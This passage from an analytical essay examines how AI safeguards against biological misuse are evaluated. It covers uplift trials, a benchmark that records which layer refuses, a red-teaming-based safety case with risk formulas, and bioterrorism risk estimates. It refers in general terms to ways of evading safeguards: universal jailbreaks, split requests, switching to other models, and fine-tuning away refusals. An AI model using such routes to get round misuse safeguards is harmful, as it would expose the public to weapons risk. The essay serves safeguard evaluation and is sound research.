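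Anthropic's test also suggests an inexpensive way to supplement new trials. A company could run one trial with an unguarded model, save the participants' requests, and test every later version of the guard on those requests. This would show how much of the help each version would have blocked, but not what the participants would have done after being blocked.

A trial can show what people do after a safeguard blocks them, provided they are free to do it. On Claude Fable 5, for example, blocked users still get an answer, because Anthropic sends their requests to a less capable model. Participants should be able to use that answer, rephrase the question or go elsewhere, and they need a reason to make the effort. Zhang and colleagues paid an hourly rate, with no performance bonus, to most of the people who answered their written questions, and argued that this left little incentive to cheat.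 Hourly pay would also leave little incentive to spend days trying to get past a safeguard, so a trial of safeguards should pay for results.

Control groups without AI access are becoming harder to maintain. Hong and colleagues blocked AI models on participants' laptops and on the laboratory network, but four of the 76 people in the internet-only group still reported using AI tools occasionally. Zhang and colleagues had to steer their control group away from the AI summaries in ordinary search results. Letting the control group use anything except the model under test may be more realistic. The trial would then measure that model's advantage over the alternatives.

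The number of participants needed is probably the biggest obstacle. Suppose 7% of people complete a laboratory project without a model, 12% with a guarded model and 17% with an unguarded one, so that safeguards remove half of the uplift. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 775 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the guarded and unguarded groups. The total of roughly 2,300 people is 15 times as many as in the Active Site trial, which cost $1.9 million. If the success rates were 20%, 40% and 60%, about 95 people per group would be enough. A three-group laboratory trial is therefore affordable only if current models help novices much more than the models of 2025 seemed to. Trials of written planning tasks, where the uplift has been larger, would be cheaper but provide weaker evidence about practical success.

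Even a good trial would measure the share of uplift removed for only one task, one kind of participant and one version of the safeguards. Anthropic substantially changed Fable 5's biology guard about two months after releasing the model, far sooner than anyone could run a large laboratory trial and report the results.

### Comparing forms of access on benchmarks

Benchmark questions are a much cheaper substitute for participants. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) uses them to compare different forms of access to commercial models, with and without an added guard. In this paper, "uplift" means a change in benchmark results relative to a reference form of access, whereas biological uplift usually means a change in what a person can do.

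Mahato's main idea is to record which layer stopped each request. Requests reach the added guard only if they pass the provider's own safeguards, so a test that records only the final refusal could attribute refusals to the added guard for requests that never reached it. Mahato also measured selectivity, which is how much more often a system intervenes on potentially dangerous questions than on matched harmless ones. A system that refuses everything has a selectivity of zero.

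Two of six combinations of model and added guard met the criteria Mahato set in advance. Both used Claude Opus, for which the provider's own refusals alone gave a selectivity of 55.3 percentage points. One added guard lowered this by 4.3 points and the other left it unchanged. Someone who saw only the final refusals might have concluded that both guards worked, although neither improved selectivity.

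The two combinations still distinguished dangerous questions from harmless ones on 104 new pairs, but they interfered with too many of the harmless ones. The upper confidence bounds on the interference rate were 51.8% and 40.9%, above Mahato's limit of 20%.

Mahato then looked for an automatic grader that could identify the dangerous information left in an answer after a guard had edited it. None of the graders passed the qualification tests, so the study can't show that a redacted answer was any less useful to an attacker. Mahato explicitly makes no claim about reduced biological risk.

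This approach is inexpensive and safe, since it uses existing questions and involves no laboratory work. The added guards were only examples for testing the method, so the results are not evidence about the guards companies use. But companies could use the same method to measure how much of their own systems' protection comes from refusals and how much from the classifier guard. This would be especially useful for customised models, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals without affecting the guard.

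### From red-teaming effort to risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds for misuse. A company makes an inability case by arguing that the model lacks the dangerous skill, and a control case by arguing that safeguards keep people from using it. The company needs a control case once it can no longer rule out the skill.

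Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through a control case for a hypothetical company. It turns red-teaming results into an estimate of risk as follows:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered. The company records how many each person has fulfilled after each hour of effort, and grades the answers against those of an unguarded model.
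3. A separate test estimates how much time attackers would lose when the company bans their accounts, and the company adds this to the red-teamers' hours.
4. Experts estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with the time invested, both without the model and with an unguarded version. They also estimate how long attackers would be willing to persist.
5. The company adds the time spent evading safeguards to the time the project would take with the unguarded model. Some attackers who would have finished now give up first, and the estimated risk falls.

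The mathematics is fairly simple. Write *p*(*t*) for the chance of success after time *t*, *f*(*t*) for the distribution of time that attackers will invest, *a* for the number of attempts per year and *D* for the expected damage from a success. Then

annual risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The calculation uses a different curve for each situation: *p*₀ without the model, *p*₁ with an unguarded model and *p*₂ with a guarded one. If an attacker makes *n* requests at a rate of *Q* per day, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes *E*(*n*) days, then

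*p*₂(*n*/*Q* + *E*(*n*)) = *p*₁(*n*/*Q*).

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. The added risk from the guarded model is its annual risk minus the annual risk without it. (The published formula for the risk without the model contains the unguarded model's curve, apparently by mistake.)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use one a day. With an unguarded model, the project takes 60 working days and has a 30% chance of success. If red-teamers need five hours to get each answer from the guarded model, the safeguards add 300 hours, or 37.5 eight-hour days.

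| Access | Working days for a 30% chance | Attackers who would persist that long | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 | 5% | 1.5% |
| Unguarded model | 60 | 40% | 12% |
| Guarded model | 97.5 | 15% | 4.5% |

Without safeguards, the model adds 10.5 percentage points of uplift, and the safeguards remove 7.5 of them, or 71%. But if 35% of attackers were willing to persist for 97.5 days, the safeguards would remove only 14% of the uplift. The red-teaming result is the same in both cases, but the share of uplift removed depends heavily on how long attackers persist, which red-teaming can't measure.

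This method still makes much better use of red-teaming than a count of universal jailbreaks does. It counts every request fulfilled, so a jailbreak that gets answers to only five of eight questions affects the result. Red-teamers may also break requests into parts, consult other AI models and look for jailbreaks on black markets, all of which a real attacker could do. If the real requests are too sensitive to show red-teamers, the company can substitute safer ones, but it has to show that its safeguards guard against those just as thoroughly.

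Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. One is that a model affects risk only by changing how long a project takes. They also assume that an attempt takes at least two weeks and that attackers make the same requests whether or not the model has safeguards. They admit that the argument is hard to make when a few requests could cause great harm. The calculation can't settle the dispute over whether brief help is enough, because it assumes an answer. The curve *p*₀ must also account for the help attackers could get from other models. If experts estimate it as though attackers had only the internet, they will overstate how much uplift the safeguards remove.

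The hypothetical company keeps testing after release and promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appeared and completely defeated the safeguards, but the estimated risk took three months to cross the company's threshold. That suggests a month is fast enough, although the three-month figure depends on the example's invented settings.

The weakest claim in the example safety case may be that the safeguards will stay in place. The claim relies on the company's own procedures and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be both able and motivated to remove them. But Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its human feedback platforms for eleven months, and no outsider was involved. A real safety case would need regular checks that the safeguards are running.

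Companies can also change the threshold. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to be a model that could "significantly help" attackers, and is now one that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, its models may meet the old description but not the new one. The old wording was vague, which was a reason to change it, but a company can make a safety case easier to pass by raising the threshold.

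Clymer and colleagues built their example on the five steps in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is enough. The Institute recommends that third parties gather or assess some of the evidence.

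These steps cost less than a trial, but they do not require anyone to measure uplift. The first step therefore matters most, because the goal a company states for its safeguards determines what evidence it needs. Jailbreak resistance figures are the right evidence if the goal is to make universal jailbreaks rare, but a company that says novices must gain little from the model also needs evidence about how much people gain from it.

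### Estimating the chance of an attack

Clymer and colleagues leave experts to estimate the number of attempts and the damage. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to estimate both for individuals or very small groups who want to start an epidemic. Righetti, who works at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, later co-authored the Active Site trial. The model multiplies estimates of how many people have a relevant background, what share could make a virus, what share could carry out an attack without being stopped, and what share would try in a given year. It also includes the chance that an attack causes an epidemic and the number of deaths that would follow.

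In the main scenario, AI enables a further 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a dangerous virus, and also helps attackers plan. Righetti estimated that this would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from such a virus from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Eleven reviewers, including subject experts and superforecasters, estimated a somewhat smaller increase, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

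Righetti thought the weakest estimates included those of how many people would try and whether a virus would spread. These inputs are also the hardest to improve with an experiment.

The estimates assume no further safeguards. Righetti wrote that classifiers and other measures could greatly reduce the risk, but did not say by how much. A three-group trial could show how much of the 10-point increase remains when people use a model with safeguards. The Active Site trial found no increase, but the top of its range was about 11 points, so it could not quite rule out Righetti's scenario. In addition, most of its participants were undergraduates, not graduates.

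The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveys 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Their median estimate for the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus, and fell to 0.4% if safeguards were also in place. On these figures, safeguards would remove 89% of the added risk.

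However, the experts had to imagine that, alongside jailbreak protection, governments had banned open weights for frontier models and required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The open-weights ban would largely close off one of the main alternatives for a blocked attacker, so the 89% figure doesn't measure what jailbreak protection would achieve in a world with capable open-weight models.

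Converting trial results into risk is also uncertain. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters, whose median estimate of outbreak risk was 1.3% if half of novices completed the core laboratory tasks, only about four times their estimate if 5% did.

### Adding up the threat paths

A simple calculation shows why strong jailbreak resistance may leave most of the risk in place. Suppose 40% of the risk that a model adds runs through universal jailbreaks. If the safeguards block 95% of that part and do nothing about the rest, the total falls by

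0.40 × 0.95 = 38%.

Of the 62% that remains, only two percentage points run through universal jailbreaks. Blocking them perfectly would therefore achieve little more.

The reduction is smaller if blocked attackers switch to another threat path. Write *w* for the share of risk on the blocked path, *b* for the share of that path blocked, *s* for the share of blocked attackers who switch, and *k* for their chance of success afterwards, relative to what it would have been. Then

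fall in total risk = *w* × *b* × (1 − *s* × *k*).

| Blocked attackers who switch (*s*) | Relative chance of success (*k*) | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 38% |
| Half | 80% | 23% |
| All | 80% | 8% |
| All | 100% | 0% |

All of these weights are invented, and the real ones could be more favourable. In 2025 Anthropic called widely available universal jailbreaks "by far the clearest and most compelling avenue" to catastrophic misuse. If 80% of the risk came from them, blocking 95% would cut the total by 76%, before accounting for any switching. Safeguards against universal jailbreaks probably also stop some narrow jailbreaks and split requests, which would increase the reduction. But open-weight models have improved a great deal since 2025, so switching is probably more attractive now.

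| Input | What public evidence exists |
|---|---|
| *w*, share of risk through universal jailbreaks | Anthropic considers this the most likely path but gives no number |
| *b*, share of that path blocked | Jailbreak resistance figures, though they usually count attempts or hours, not attackers |
| *s*, share of blocked attackers who switch | A few cases, such as the reseller platform that sent refused requests to other models |
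| *k*, relative chance of success after switching | Benchmarks of the alternatives, but no trial of blocked users |

Published red-teaming mainly provides evidence about *b*. But raising *w* from 10% to 80% makes the reduction eight times as large, while raising *b* from 95% to 99.5% makes it about 5% larger. More research on the other three inputs would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than another round of the same red-teaming.

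### What companies withhold

Companies may have better evidence on some of these inputs than they publish. Anthropic said it redacted its 2025 safeguards report to protect proprietary information, avoid helping attackers, and hold back preliminary analysis. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it redacted an entire appendix, including the appendix's title.

The second reason is the strongest. A company that published its weights for each threat path would tell attackers which path it considered most promising. Publishing which requests get past a guard would be worse, but group averages from a trial reveal much less. Anthropic has published a chart of scores for the three groups in its 2025 trial without publishing the jailbreak.

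Outside evaluators can sometimes see what the public cannot, although their access, information and time are often limited. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers another part of the February report, METR read a draft of an internal review and a version that included five passages missing from the public one. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of its questions. A reviewer with similar access to the biology section could check whether the secret threat model supports the public argument. To confirm that a guard is running on every platform, the reviewer would also need to send test requests or inspect the system's records.

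The AI Security Institute suggests a reasonable compromise, in which developers share their full justification with relevant third parties and publish a version that may be redacted. It accepts that not every party needs to see commercially sensitive details. The arrangement would let a reviewer confirm the three scores from a trial, for example, while the tasks stayed secret, though the public would still have to trust the reviewer.

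### The case for an imperfect figure

Jailbreak resistance figures can be useful even if nobody knows how they relate to uplift. An engineer who changes a safeguard needs to know within days whether the change weakened it. A fixed set of questions can show this quickly enough, but a trial with hundreds of people can't. Anthropic used such a set to compare its automated red-teaming system with its bounties, and reached its goal for internal red-teaming ahead of a January 2027 deadline. This kind of test can show which safeguard is weaker, and where, but not how much uplift either one removes.

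A published figure also gives a company a reason to keep improving. If a rival's model is much harder to jailbreak, customers and governments can ask why. This pressure probably helps, since universal jailbreaks were easy to find for most models before companies began adding classifier guards.

Engineers may improve the figure at the expense of things it doesn't measure. A team that must stop universal jailbreaks on eight familiar questions has little reason to work on split requests or check for platforms where the guard is off. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiding the test requests from the people who build the safeguards, which makes it harder to tune a guard to the test. Companies could also track a few other inexpensive figures, such as the share of traffic that the guard covers and the number of narrow jailbreaks.
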